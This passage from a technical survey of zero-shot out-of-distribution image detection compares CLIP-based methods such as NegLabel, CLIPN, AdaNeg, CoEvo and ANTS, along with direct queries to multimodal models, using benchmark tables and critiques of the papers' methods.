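| Average | 87.3% | 89.9% | 91.0% |

In the two tests with the most unseen classes, the trained classifier beat ZOC by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and tied with it on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-100 difference is smaller than ZOC's standard deviation across splits, which was about 2 points.

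ZOC can fail when a known name matches an image better than any generated word does. It gave some images of tractors low scores for being unseen because they resembled the known classes "school bus" and "go-kart". It also accepted a picture of guacamole that matched the known name "frying pan".

Jiang and colleagues object that generated words can also cause the opposite error, because the decoder describes known-class images too. If "dog" is on the list and the decoder produces "puppy", removing duplicates won't delete "puppy". A dog picture that matches both words equally well then scores only 0.5, and if the decoder adds "hound" and "pup" with the same similarity, the score falls to 0.25.

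They tried to build a stronger ZOC for ImageNet-1k. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, described each test image. It often wrote "dog" where the ImageNet name was "Alaskan Malamute", so they used ChatGPT to remove words that resembled a known name. Average FPR95 was still 85%, about twice MCM's. The result is weak evidence about the original detector because it comes from a reconstruction by researchers with a competing method, but it does show that filtering out synonyms is difficult when the list has a thousand names.

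### NegLabel and the dictionary

Jiang and colleagues' own detector, NegLabel, avoids guessing. It takes 10,000 negative labels from WordNet and uses the same ones for every image. The candidates are all of WordNet's nouns and adjectives, tens of thousands of words. (Whether a benchmark built from WordNet makes this look better than it is was discussed earlier.)

The selection step, NegMining, looks for words that are far from the known names, so that known-class images won't match them. It would be more direct to look for words far from images of the known classes, but a zero-shot user has no such images. For a candidate word w, the distance to the known list is

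d(w) = the 5th percentile of −cos(w, y₁), …, −cos(w, y_K)

where cos(w, yₖ) is the cosine similarity between the text vectors of the candidate and known name k. NegMining keeps the 10,000 words with the largest d(w). If it used the smallest distance instead of the 5th percentile, one unusual known name could exclude every word near it. With 1,000 known names, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest name.

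NegLabel then divides the 10,000 labels into 100 groups, computes a score for each group using the shared formula at τ = 0.01, and averages the scores.

Grouping the negative labels protects a known-class image from a single coincidental match. Suppose a dog photograph matches "dog" at 0.30 and an unsuitable negative label at 0.32, and all other labels are negligible. With one large group, the photograph scores about 0.12. With 100 groups, it scores 0.12 in the group containing the unsuitable label and nearly 1 in the other 99, so the average is 0.99.

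But grouping would protect an OOD image in the same way. If the fox photograph matched only the label "fox", it would also average 0.99. Grouping can help only if OOD images tend to match labels in many groups while known-class images match few. Results on ImageNet-1k suggest that they do, since grouping lowered average FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%. Grouping made almost no difference with randomly chosen words.

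Selecting the labels takes a few minutes, and scoring an image takes about one millisecond longer than ordinary CLIP classification.

### The argument for many labels

Jiang and colleagues use a simplified detector to explain why thousands of labels should help. It counts how many negative labels an image matches above some fixed similarity and rejects the image if the count is too high. Let p₁ be the chance that a known-class image matches any one negative label, and p₂ the chance for an OOD image, with p₁ < p₂. If the matches are independent, the counts follow binomial distributions with means Mp₁ and Mp₂. For large M these are close to normal distributions, and the error rate is

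FPR95 ≈ Φ( [1.645 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) − √M · (p₂ − p₁)] / √(p₂(1 − p₂)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difference between the mean counts grows in proportion to M, while their spread grows only with √M, so more labels separate the two kinds of image better.

A thousand labels together provide a lot of information even though each provides very little. If p₁ = 5% and p₂ = 7%, FPR95 is about 73% with 100 labels, 14% with 1,000, and practically zero with 10,000.

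With real labels, adding more helps only up to a point. NegLabel's FPR95 on ImageNet-1k fell from 36% with 1,000 labels to 25% with 10,000, then rose to 27% with 20,000 and 32% with 50,000. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons. WordNet contains many words with similar meanings, so their matches aren't independent, and an image that matches one word for a tree will probably match several others. Adding labels also means accepting words closer to the known names, which raises p₁.

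They also ran the counting detector itself, using a similarity of 0.25 as the cut-off for a match with a negative label. Its AUROC was 99% on plants but only 62% on the Places scenes, so for most scenes the detector needs the known names too.

### Results with different sources of names

The table compares the methods' FPR95, with ImageNet-1k as the known list and CLIP-B/16 as the model. The EOE row comes from Cao and colleagues. The other rows come from Jiang and colleagues, whose figures for MCM differ slightly from those given earlier.

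| Source of negative labels | Plants | SUN scenes | Places scenes | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| Captions (ZOC, rebuilt with LLaVA) | 87.3% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 85.2% |
| Language model (EOE) | 12.3% | 20.4% | 30.2% | 57.5% | 30.1% |
| WordNet (NegLabel) | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| True names | 1.5% | 7.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% | 14.7% |

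NegLabel's average AUROC was 94.2%, compared with 90.8% for MCM. Its FPR95 was also lower than the 37.9% of the best detector in the comparison that trained on ImageNet images. CLIPN, which learns negation from captioned images, had a higher average FPR95 than NegLabel, at 31.1%, but did slightly better on Places and textures.

On plants, NegLabel scores within half a point of using the true names. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's many animals and foods, which leave plant words far from most of the known names. WordNet also covers textures better than the language model does, perhaps because its adjectives include "striped" and "dotted". The language model does better on Places.

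Even the true names leave an FPR95 of 25% on Places, probably in part because of the ImageNet objects in its pictures, mentioned earlier.

NegLabel also works well on narrow lists. With 200 bird species as the known classes, its average FPR95 on the same four collections was 0.13%, compared with 7.1% for MCM. With 101 foods, it was 0.4%, compared with 1.9%. A street scene or a texture can match thousands of labels that have nothing to do with birds or food.

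The difference is also large when known-class images look unusual. On sketches of ImageNet classes, NegLabel's FPR95 was 27% and MCM's was 70%. On a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other artistic versions, the figures were 21% and 77%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to NegLabel's formula, which sums over the known names. They show a photograph of a husky in a shark costume, which CLIP labels "great white shark" while also giving some probability to two sled-dog breeds. No single name gets a high probability, so MCM's score is low. But all three names are known classes, so the sum of their probabilities stays high.

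NegLabel would accept this husky but call it a shark. It does well at rejecting OOD images but not at choosing the right name. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the sum is not clearly better than the largest known-name value. Without grouping, the sum had an AUROC of 93.8% and an FPR95 of 28.2%, while the largest value had 93.5% and 27.5%.

### The effect of the prompt

Part of NegLabel's advantage comes from an unusual prompt. It encodes every label as "The nice …", as in "The nice dog." Here is how other wordings affected its average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k:

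| Prompt | FPR95, average | FPR95, textures |
|---|---|---|
| "A dark photo of a dog." | 54.0% | 86.9% |
| "A photo of a dog." | 36.8% | 72.1% |
| "A good photo of a dog." | 32.7% | 61.9% |
| "Dog." | 28.3% | 59.3% |
| "The nice dog." | 25.4% | 43.6% |

With an ordinary prompt, NegLabel's FPR95 is 36.8%, only 7 points below MCM's, whereas the gap is 18 points with the chosen prompt. Textures account for nearly two thirds of the difference between the two prompts.

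Jiang and colleagues suggest that extra neutral words make the text vectors of all labels more alike, so NegMining selects worse labels. This seems plausible, since the sentences for different labels then have most of their words in common. They also suggest that positive words lower the similarity between OOD images and the known names.

The prompt comparison used the same OOD collections as the main results, so a developer could not have chosen "The nice" this way before knowing which OOD images would appear. The reported FPR95 of 25.4% may therefore be a little lower than a user should expect. Other settings matter less. Using 5,000 to 20,000 labels gives an FPR95 within about 1.3 points of the best result, and the number of groups hardly matters once there are at least 50. The same settings also work with other versions of CLIP, giving an FPR95 of 24.8% for CLIP-L/14 and 30.7% for ResNet-50.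 With ALIGN, a different image-text model, it is 39.7%.

### Labels that describe known images

A negative label harms detection if it matches images of a known class. In the earlier daisy example from Ansari and colleagues, the shared formula gives the picture a score of only 0.05 when "daisy" is the known name and "blue-eyed african daisy" is the negative label.

NegMining is supposed to remove words like this, but the 5th percentile lets some of them through. ImageNet has very few flower classes, so a label for a kind of daisy may be extremely close to "daisy", but its 50th-closest known name is probably an animal or an object. This makes its d(w) large, and NegMining can select it. Any word that closely resembles fewer than about 50 of the 1,000 known names can pass.

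Jiang and colleagues also tested using the single closest name instead, and average FPR95 rose slightly, from 25.4% to 26.8%. Most of the increase came from textures. The stricter rule removes some harmful labels, but apparently also some useful ones.

*NegRefine*, a detector from Ansari and colleagues, addresses two kinds of harmful label they found in NegLabel and a related method, CSP. Some are subcategories of known classes, such as a kind of daisy, and others are proper nouns. A proper noun can match a picture because of where it was taken or who appears in it, so a photograph of a yellow taxi may match the name of a city.

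The language-model filter mentioned earlier fixes this by separating names that could be kinds of a known class from names that are only similar to it, which cosine similarity can't do. "African daisy" and "sunflower" might be equally close to "daisy", but only the first could be a kind of daisy. The result then depends on what the language model classifies as a daisy, which may differ from what the user means by the word.

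When Jiang and colleagues replaced WordNet with the titles of English Wikipedia articles, NegLabel's average FPR95 rose to 47.8%, worse than MCM, which uses no negative labels. With French titles it was 54.7%. Proper nouns may also explain these poor results, since many article titles are names of people and places. A list of 370,000 English words, from which they again kept only nouns and adjectives, did much better at 30.6%. The Wikipedia results don't support their description of NegLabel as robust to the choice of word source.

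Filtering can't help when a picture shows both a known object and an object named by a negative label. The earlier photograph of a bee on a flower scores only 0.15 when "bee" is the known name and "tickseed sunflower" is the negative label. There is no reason to remove this label, since the flower isn't a kind of bee, and it would help reject pictures of flowers alone. *NegRefine* instead adds a term to the score for pictures that match both known and negative labels. As with GL-MCM, this makes the detector more likely to accept any picture that contains a known object.

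### Labels too far from the known names

Selecting distant words has a cost of its own, which is clearest when there are few labels. Jiang and colleagues compared NegMining's choices with random words from WordNet, and the table gives average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k:

| Number of labels | Farthest from the known names | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.2% | 45.0% |
| 200 | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.1% | 35.7% |
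| 5,000 | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| 10,000 | 25.4% | 34.7% |
| 50,000 | 31.7% | 34.0% |

The 100 most distant words give an AUROC of 53%, close to chance, because they are far from the OOD images as well as the known ones, like "cathedral" and "carburettor" in the fox example. Choosing words by distance only becomes better than choosing them at random somewhere above 1,000 labels, when the selection includes words for things people photograph.

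In another experiment, they separated the effect of the number of labels from the effect of their distance from the known names. With one random group of 100 labels from the 10,000 that NegMining had selected, FPR95 was 36.6%. This is lower than with 100 random words from all of WordNet, and far lower than with the 100 most distant ones. The best labels are therefore moderately far from the known names, and ranking by distance alone puts less effective labels first.

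The same rule makes near-OOD detection harder. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so the name of an unlisted breed is close to far more than 50 known names. Its d(w) is therefore small, and NegMining will tend to exclude it. A picture of that breed then has no suitable negative label to match. Depending on how many similar classes the user's list contains, the rule can admit a kind of daisy, which causes a wrong rejection, or leave out an unlisted dog breed, which causes a wrong acceptance.

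NegLabel still improves on MCM in Jiang and colleagues' near-OOD tests, but the size of the improvement varies widely. With ImageNet-20 as the known list and ImageNet-10 as OOD, FPR95 fell from 13.0% to 4.6%. With the two datasets swapped, it fell from 6.0% to 5.1%. With ImageNet-100 as the known list and ImageNet-10 as OOD, it fell from 60% to 40%, so the detector still accepted two in five OOD images.

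A language model can supply closer names, which is the aim of EOE's near-OOD request, but closer names can again be harmful labels. In one of their tests, Cao and colleagues therefore had to discard guesses that were too similar to a known name.

*NegAS* (2026) combines the two approaches for object detection. A language model proposes the candidates, and a distance rule selects among them. The rule measures each candidate's similarity to every known name and keeps the candidates whose lowest similarity is smallest. Object detectors draw a box around each object in an image and name it, so the negative labels apply to boxes instead of whole images.

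Taken literally, that rule is a weak safeguard against harmful labels. If the known names are "dog" and "lorry", the candidate "puppy" has a low minimum similarity because it is unlike "lorry", so the rule can keep it even though it describes a dog. Jiang and colleagues tested a similar rule by replacing the 5th percentile with the 95th, so that d(w) measured the distance to the least similar known names. FPR95 on ImageNet-1k rose from 25.4% to 28.1%. Even when the average loss is modest, errors can still be serious for a few known classes, since a label like "puppy" affects only pictures of dogs.

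Another limitation of all these rules is that they compare words with other words, while the detector compares the selected words with images. Two names can be far apart as text and still match the same pictures, as "bee" and "tickseed sunflower" do, because bees often appear on flowers. Without images of the known classes, a selection rule cannot directly find such pairs. *NegRefine* deals with them only when it scores an image.

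If the known classes are moth species, negative labels from a dictionary should work well for rejecting images of leaves, spiders and raindrops. They are much less useful for rejecting an unlisted moth species. Adding the word "moth" would also lower the scores of the known species, because it matches them too.

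## Methods that add training, test images or a multimodal language model

A rule that only compares words can't determine which images those words will match. Some detectors address this by adding to CLIP and the word list. They train an extra text encoder on captioned images, learn from the test images as they arrive, or use a multimodal language model such as LLaVA.

### Why "not a photo of a dog" works poorly

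If CLIP handled negation well, a detector could reject OOD images without guessing what they show. It could compare an image with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo without a dog", do the same for every other known class name, and reject the image if the negated sentence matched better every time.

Wang and colleagues tested whether CLIP can make this comparison. They took the dog pictures in CIFAR-10 and measured their similarity to texts about dogs, texts about cats, and negated versions of both. The four sets of similarities overlapped almost completely, although the pictures should have matched the dog texts and the "no cat" texts best. The test was small and the researchers were proposing a remedy, but *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes a similar finding to the developers of LSN, a method that learns negative prompts for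 each class.

The likely cause, as with the earlier prompt "the opposite of", is that captions rarely mention what a picture lacks. The sentences "a photo of a dog" and "a photo without a dog" then get similar vectors. Suppose a dog photograph has similarities of 0.30 and 0.29 with these sentences, and a fox photograph has 0.26 and 0.25. The first similarity is 0.01 higher for both photographs, so comparing the two similarities doesn't help determine whether a picture shows a dog.

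LSN and a related method, NegPrompt, learn their negative prompts from images of the known classes, which a zero-shot user doesn't have. CLIPN, from Wang and colleagues, learns negation from other images.

### How CLIPN learns negation

CLIPN keeps CLIP's image encoder and text encoder unchanged and adds a second text encoder for negated sentences. This "no" encoder starts as a copy of the original, and only the copy changes during training:

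1. Take a batch of N images with their captions.
2. Turn each caption into a negated text. One version of CLIPN picks a handwritten phrase at random, such as "a photo without …". The main version replaces the negative words with 16 learned vectors.
3. Treat a negated caption as false for its own image and true for every other image in the batch.
4. Adjust the "no" encoder, and any learned vectors, to fit these labels.

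For a picture captioned "a brown dog on a beach", the text "a photo without a brown dog on a beach" is false, and "a photo without a red bus" is true. The rule in step 3 makes a mistake when two pictures in a batch show brown dogs on beaches, because it treats each picture's negated caption as true of the other. Batches of 2,048 images probably contain some pairs like this.

Let fᵢ be the vector of image i, gⱼ the vector of caption j, and hⱼ the vector of its negated version. CLIPN computes the probability that the negated version fits the image better:

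pᵢⱼ = exp(fᵢ·hⱼ / τ) / [exp(fᵢ·gⱼ / τ) + exp(fᵢ·hⱼ / τ)]

The first of two losses lowers this probability for an image's own caption and raises it for all the others:

L₁ = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 − pᵢᵢ) − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} log pᵢⱼ

The second loss pushes each caption and its negated version apart:

L₂ = (1/N) Σᵢ (2 − ‖gᵢ − hᵢ‖)

All the vectors have length 1, so the distance between any two is at most 2, which occurs when they point in opposite directions.

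If L₂ reached zero, CLIPN would stop being useful, because h would equal −g and the probability would become 1 / (1 + exp(2f·g / τ)), which depends only on the image's similarity to the ordinary caption. The "no" encoder adds information only where its vectors differ from the exact opposites of the ordinary caption vectors, and L₁ keeps them different. L₂ does help in moderation. Adding it to L₁ raised AUROC by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points on the four usual OOD collections.

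Wang and colleagues trained CLIPN on four consumer graphics cards for ten passes through CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images. Once trained, CLIPN encodes each known name with both of its text encoders and can reuse the resulting vectors for every image, so scoring takes about 0.01% more computation than with ordinary CLIP.

### CLIPN's results

CLIPN combines its probabilities into a score in two ways, which the next section describes. CLIPN-C uses only the negated version of the best-matching name, and CLIPN-A uses all the names. The known classes here are those of ImageNet-1k, and the image encoder is the B/16 size.

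| Detector | CLIP weights | Plants, FPR95 | Textures, FPR95 | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | Laion-2B | 60.9% | 48.7% | 52.5% | 88.8% |
| MCM | OpenAI | 30.9% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 90.8% |
| CLIPN-C | Laion-2B | 28.6% | 56.6% | 38.6% | 86.4% |
| CLIPN-A | Laion-2B | 23.9% | 40.8% | 31.1% | 93.1% |

Wang and colleagues present CLIPN's main gain as an 11.6-point improvement in FPR95 over MCM. The comparison is unequal because CLIPN had extra training and started from different weights, as they copied MCM's figures from the original paper instead of running MCM on their own version of CLIP. They did run the highest-similarity baseline on the same weights, and CLIPN-A improves on it by 21.4 points.

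As with the earlier comparison, neither figure separates the effect of negation from that of the extra captions. A fairer control would train a second encoder on the same captions without negating them. The choice of score also matters. CLIPN-C has a lower FPR95 than MCM but also a lower AUROC.

The wording of the negated text matters less than the training. CLIPN-A averaged an AUROC of 91.5% with handwritten phrases. On textures, the handwritten phrases outperformed the learned vectors, 92.2% to 90.9%.

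Results are weaker when the unseen classes resemble the known ones. Wang and colleagues repeated two of ZOC's near-OOD tests. CLIPN-A's AUROC was 90.1% on the CIFAR-10 split and 82.5% on the CIFAR-100 split, compared with 93.0% and 82.1% for ZOC. ZOC started from stronger weights in these tests, which may explain its lead on CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR-100 split, CLIPN-A accepted 66% of the OOD images at the FPR95 threshold.

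Wang and colleagues are unsure whether CLIPN works on specialised pictures such as medical or satellite images.

### AdaNeg stores test images

A detector in use receives pictures of the unseen classes all the time, without labels. Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *AdaNeg*, use some of those pictures to improve NegLabel, the dictionary-based detector from the previous section. AdaNeg starts with NegLabel's 10,000 negative labels and an empty memory, and processes each image as follows:

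1. Compute the image's NegLabel score.
2. If the score is below 0.25, treat the image as OOD and store its vector under the negative label it matches best. If the score is 0.75 or more, store the vector under the best-matching known name. Otherwise, store nothing.
3. Keep at most ten images per label. When a label is full, replace its least certain image, but only if the new one is more certain.
4. Give every label a new vector, which is a weighted average of its text vector and its stored images. The weight of each is exp(−5.5 · (1 − c)), where c is its cosine similarity to the current image.
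5. Apply the formula for negative labels to these new vectors, multiply the result by 0.1, and add it to the NegLabel score.

Once the memory contains a few street scenes, the next street scene can match them much more closely than it matches any word. On ImageNet-1k, average FPR95 fell from 25.4% with NegLabel to 18.9% with AdaNeg. Most of the improvement came from SUN scenes (20.5% to 9.5%) and textures (43.6% to 31.3%), while Places barely changed (35.6% to 34.3%).

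Both detectors use the same CLIP weights, labels and prompt and differ only in their use of the test images, so the 6.5-point gap measures how much the test images improve NegLabel.

AdaNeg requires no training, but it needs about 215 megabytes of memory for the ImageNet list and processes 476 images per second, compared with 592 for NegLabel. Zhang and Zhang found that CLIPN takes over 24 hours to train and then processes 605 images per second.

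AdaNeg tends to reinforce its initial classification, because the published procedure stores an image before computing its final score. When the detector treats an image as OOD, it stores the image's vector under a negative label. It then compares the image with a memory that includes that vector, so the match is nearly perfect. If NegLabel mistakes an unlisted moth for a listed one, the detector stores the moth's vector under the listed name, and the match reinforces the mistake. The memory can correct NegLabel mainly for images that the detector doesn't store, such as those scoring between 0.25 and 0.75.

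### CoEvo also changes the words

*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* introduces CoEvo, which stores images much as AdaNeg does but also adds words to the negative labels as it goes:

1. Score the image against the text labels and against the stored images, with a weight of 0.8 on the text.
2. If the score is clearly low, add the five dictionary words closest to the image to the negative labels. If it is clearly high, add the five words farthest from the image.
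3. Store the image's vector, as AdaNeg does.
4. Compute both scores again and combine them with the weights reversed, so that the stored images now count for 0.8.

CoEvo does not update the memory or labels when the score is near a threshold that it adjusts to the test images. The weights change because the memory contains little at first but later becomes more informative than the words.

Adding words and storing images work best together. On ImageNet-1k, average FPR95 was 25.0% with neither, 21.8% with only new words, 17.4% with only stored images, and 10.2% with both. With both, AUROC was 98.0%.

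The paper's abstract reports a 45.98% reduction in FPR95 compared with "strong negative-label baselines". This matches the relative reduction from AdaNeg's 18.92% to CoEvo's 10.22%, a fall of 8.7 percentage points. Like CoEvo, AdaNeg learns from test images, so the figure doesn't measure the gain over fixed labels. Compared with the 25.4% of NegLabel, CoEvo's starting point, the relative reduction is 60%.

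The baseline is also in some doubt. A second table in the CoEvo paper, which compares running speeds, lists AdaNeg at 17.10%, which would make the reduction 40%. In the same table, CoEvo processes 408 images per second, less than half of NegLabel's 962.

When CoEvo wrongly rejects an image of a known class, it can add a synonym of that class to its negative labels. If a dog picture gets a clearly low score, for example, the five closest dictionary words may include "puppy", the kind of synonym that also causes problems for ZOC. The published rule skips only words that are already negative labels, so it would allow "puppy" to be added. Unlike ZOC, CoEvo keeps the added word for later images, which makes similar mistakes more likely.

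### Early mistakes, image order and the share of OOD images

Mistakes in AdaNeg's memory can last a long time. It replaces its least certain images first, so it keeps images stored with high confidence under the wrong name. For example, if a moth camera takes many pictures of one unlisted species on its first night, NegLabel may misclassify them with high confidence as a listed species. AdaNeg then stores up to ten of them under the listed name, and pictures of the same unlisted species from the second night match the stored images.

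Such mistakes are more common when OOD images are rare. Suppose NegLabel gives a very low score to 60% of OOD images and 2% of known-class images. With equal numbers of each, 97% of the images stored as OOD are correctly labeled. That share falls to 23% when there are 100 known-class images for every OOD image, and to 3% when there are 1,000.

Zhang and Zhang tested this by mixing ImageNet pictures with SUN scenes in different proportions:

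| Known-class images per OOD image | NegLabel, FPR95 | AdaNeg, FPR95 | AdaNeg with adjusted limits, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 22.4% | 21.0% | 20.5% |
| 1 to 1 | 21.0% | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| 10 to 1 | 20.9% | 15.6% | 13.0% |
| 100 to 1 | 21.5% | 20.7% | 15.6% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 23.7% | 26.3% | 18.4% |

AdaNeg helps most when known-class and OOD images are equally common, and at a ratio of 1,000 to 1 it does worse than NegLabel. The version in the last column fixes this by estimating the share of known-class images among its last 10,000 judgements. When nearly all of them are known, it lowers the score below which it stores an image as OOD. If 99% are known, for example, the limit drops from 0.25 to 0.005.

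CoEvo's advantage over NegLabel also shrank, from 16 points with equal numbers of known and OOD images to 5 points at 100 known images per OOD image, the most known-heavy mixture tested. That mixture contained only 100 OOD images, so each one changes FPR95 by one point.

The number of test images seems to matter less. AdaNeg's FPR95 on a mixture of ImageNet and SUN pictures was 10.1% with 900 images and 9.5% with 90,000, compared with about 20.5% for NegLabel in both cases.

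Researchers have studied the effect of image order less. Zhang and Zhang shuffled the test images three times and got AUROC values of 96.65%, 96.69% and 96.64%. But random shuffling mixes known-class and OOD images evenly throughout, whereas a real camera might record one species for a week and then another, or only rain for a night. The three shuffles don't show how well the detector would work on such sequences. The CoEvo paper doesn't test image order.

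AdaNeg also starts with an empty memory for each OOD dataset, so it adapts to plants in one run and to textures in another. The reported average is over four such runs. In actual use, images of different unseen classes arrive mixed together, with no signal for when to reset the memory.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *ANTS*, on a detector of their own that also learns from test images. They showed it near-OOD images and then far-OOD images, reversed the order, and report that it performed well both ways. It also still beat the previous best method when they replaced NegLabel with the weaker MCM for the first judgement. The detector can therefore work well despite some errors in that judgement, at least with the mixtures of images they used.

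*Activation Matters* also uses the test images. Its detector, TANL, takes the images it has judged confidently, measures how strongly they match each word in a large collection, and chooses negative labels from the words that match well. NegLabel can choose labels that are far from the OOD images as well as from the known ones. TANL avoids this problem, but it still relies on judging some images correctly first.

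### A multimodal model that writes the labels

ANTS uses a multimodal language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, to describe test images that appear to be OOD, then uses the descriptions as negative labels. It takes past test images with a NegLabel score below 0.9, keeps the lower-scoring half, and prompts LLaVA to describe each one in under eight words without using the best-matching known class name. One description is "A boat on water under a cloudy sky."

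Sentences like this don't help much with near-OOD images, because a description of an unlisted dog breed fits the listed breeds too. ANTS therefore creates a second set of labels. It finds the 8% of known classes that CLIP has predicted most often for past images and prompts LLaVA for five lookalikes of each. For a picture of a round pastry, LLaVA generated names such as "Donut", "Muffin" and "Croissant".

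Restricting the second set to the frequent classes, 8% of the total, lowered the FPR95 it achieved alone from 74% to 63% on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1k, and from 54% to 23% on far-OOD images. Lookalikes of all thousand classes include many names that describe known-class images. EOE, which asks a language model for lookalikes of every known class, had an FPR95 of 83% in the same near-OOD test, slightly worse than MCM's 79%.

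ANTS computes a score from each of the two sets of labels and averages the scores, giving more weight to the set that scores the suspected OOD images lower. Unlike with EOE, the user doesn't have to say whether to expect near-OOD or far-OOD images. Average FPR95 on the four usual collections was 11.2%, 14 points lower than NegLabel's.

LLaVA adds little to the average running time because ANTS rarely calls it. Describing an image takes 73 milliseconds, 28 times as long as running CLIP, but the average over all test images is 0.18 milliseconds, which implies one description for about every 400 images. The computer still needs enough graphics memory to hold LLaVA.

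Telling LLaVA to avoid the known class name is risky when ANTS wrongly flags a known-class image as possibly unseen. Without the word "dog", LLaVA might describe a dog as "a furry pet lying on grass", which would match many other dog pictures.

*Vision Also You Need* presents MM-OOD, a detector that also gets candidate names from a multimodal model. In far-OOD tests, MM-OOD did better than EOE when both used LLaVA-1.5 and when both used Qwen2-VL.

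### Asking the model directly

A multimodal model can also do the whole task without CLIP. Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, gave several models an image, a list of 200 ImageNet class names and an extra option, "none of these classes". Each model chose an answer and stated its confidence in every option. The score is the highest confidence among the known classes after a softmax over all the options.

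The extra option was necessary because models given only the class names often answered with the image's true class even when it wasn't on the list. That answer is informative, but a program that expects a name from the list can't use it directly.

In the table, NINCO and SSB-hard are near-OOD collections. The last two columns cover all five OOD collections in the test. OpenCLIP is an openly available version of CLIP, used here with the B/32 image encoder.

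| Model | Usable replies | Accuracy on known classes | NINCO, FPR95 | SSB-hard, FPR95 | All OOD, FPR95 | All OOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 100% | 87.4% | 62.3% | 71.5% | 61.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 89.8% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 23.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.9% | 88.8% | 21.6% | 55.2% | 33.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 86.1% | 52.9% | 78.4% | 49.0% | 73.7% |
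| InternVL2-76B | 97.4% | 88.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 71.6% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.1% |

GPT-4o rejected near-OOD images much better than OpenCLIP did. On NINCO, it accepted 22% of them at the FPR95 threshold, while OpenCLIP accepted 62%. But GPT-4o's results include only replies in the required format, which it failed to produce for 3,342 of the 23,031 images. OpenCLIP scored every image. If GPT-4o failed more often on difficult images, its results look better than they should.

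The comparison is also unequal because OpenCLIP had no negative labels and used the small B/32 encoder, while GPT-4o is a far larger model trained on undisclosed data. The test shows that GPT-4o was a better detector than a basic use of CLIP, but not that it would beat ANTS or CoEvo.

A model can have an FPR95 of 100% even when it separates most images well. InternVL2-76B did on plants, where its AUROC was 96%. Language models tend to give round numbers, so many images get identical scores. Every image for which a model puts all its confidence in "none of these classes" gets the lowest possible score. If more than 5% of known-class images get that score, the FPR95 threshold has to be set there, and every OOD image is accepted too. LLaVA-v1.6 is a different case, since its accuracy and AUROC show that it could barely do the task.

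Long class lists are likely to make the format failures worse. With 200 names, each reply must contain 201 confidences, and some replies left out classes, gave every class a confidence of zero, or chose an answer other than the one with the highest confidence. A list of 1,000 names would need 1,001 confidences per image. Kim and colleagues didn't test a list that long, and they ran only a quarter of the benchmark because of cost, time and request limits.

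Kim and colleagues also tried a two-step version called ReGuide. The model first generates some classes that resemble the image and some that don't, which are then added to the list as extra wrong answers. They report that this made the open models comparable to the commercial ones, and that GPT-4o improved mainly on near-OOD images. ReGuide requires two requests per image instead of one.

All of these models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model would score. A current model must still be queried about every picture, which adds cost, and must still give a usable reply.

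### Comparing detectors that use different information

The table lists CLIP-based detectors, with the ImageNet-1k classes as the known classes. The far-OOD column averages results over plants, SUN, Places and textures, and the near-OOD column averages them over NINCO and SSB-hard. CSP is a fixed-label method that builds its negative labels by combining adjectives with broad category words.

| Detector | What it uses besides CLIP and the known names | Far-OOD, FPR95 | Near-OOD, FPR95 |
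|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Nothing | 43.9% | 79.0% |
| CLIPN-A | Training on captioned images | 31.1% | Not reported |
| NegLabel | A dictionary | 25.4% | 69.5% |
| AdaNeg | A dictionary and the test images | 18.9% | 67.5% |
| CSP | A dictionary | 17.5% | 73.1% |
| True names | The names of the OOD classes | 14.7% | Not reported |
| ANTS | A dictionary, the test images and LLaVA | 11.2% | 61.0% |
| CoEvo | A dictionary and the test images | 10.2% | 64.6% |

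Only some pairs of rows show the effect of a single kind of information. AdaNeg and CoEvo each differ from NegLabel in using the test images. CLIPN and NegLabel differ in training, labels and weights, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of any one of these. ANTS and CoEvo both learn from the test images, and only ANTS uses a second model, LLaVA, but the higher far-OOD figure for ANTS doesn't mean that LLaVA is useless.

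CSP has a lower far-OOD figure than AdaNeg without using any test images, so better fixed labels may help as much as a memory. However, the speed table in the CoEvo paper reverses their order, with 21.3% for CSP and 17.1% for AdaNeg. Figures copied from paper to paper can differ even more. Zhang and Zhang report an average FPR95 of 23.0% for NegPrompt, while Zhu and colleagues report 37.3%.

ANTS and CoEvo both do better than a detector given the true names of the unseen classes (an oracle vocabulary). The oracle's performance is therefore an upper bound only for detectors that rely on class names. A stored image of a texture, or a sentence describing it, can match a later image of that texture better than the texture's name does.

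Near-OOD detection has improved much less than far-OOD detection. From NegLabel to CoEvo, FPR95 fell by 60% on far-OOD images but by only 7% on near-OOD images, and near-OOD AUROC barely changed, from 75.2% to 75.4%. ANTS reached a near-OOD AUROC of 82.2%, but it still accepted three in five near-OOD images at the FPR95 threshold.

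## Choosing a threshold without labelled images

FPR95 depends on a threshold set with known-class images, which a zero-shot user doesn't have, and AUROC doesn't use a threshold. Both measures show how well a detector ranks images, but neither tests a complete rule for accepting and rejecting them.

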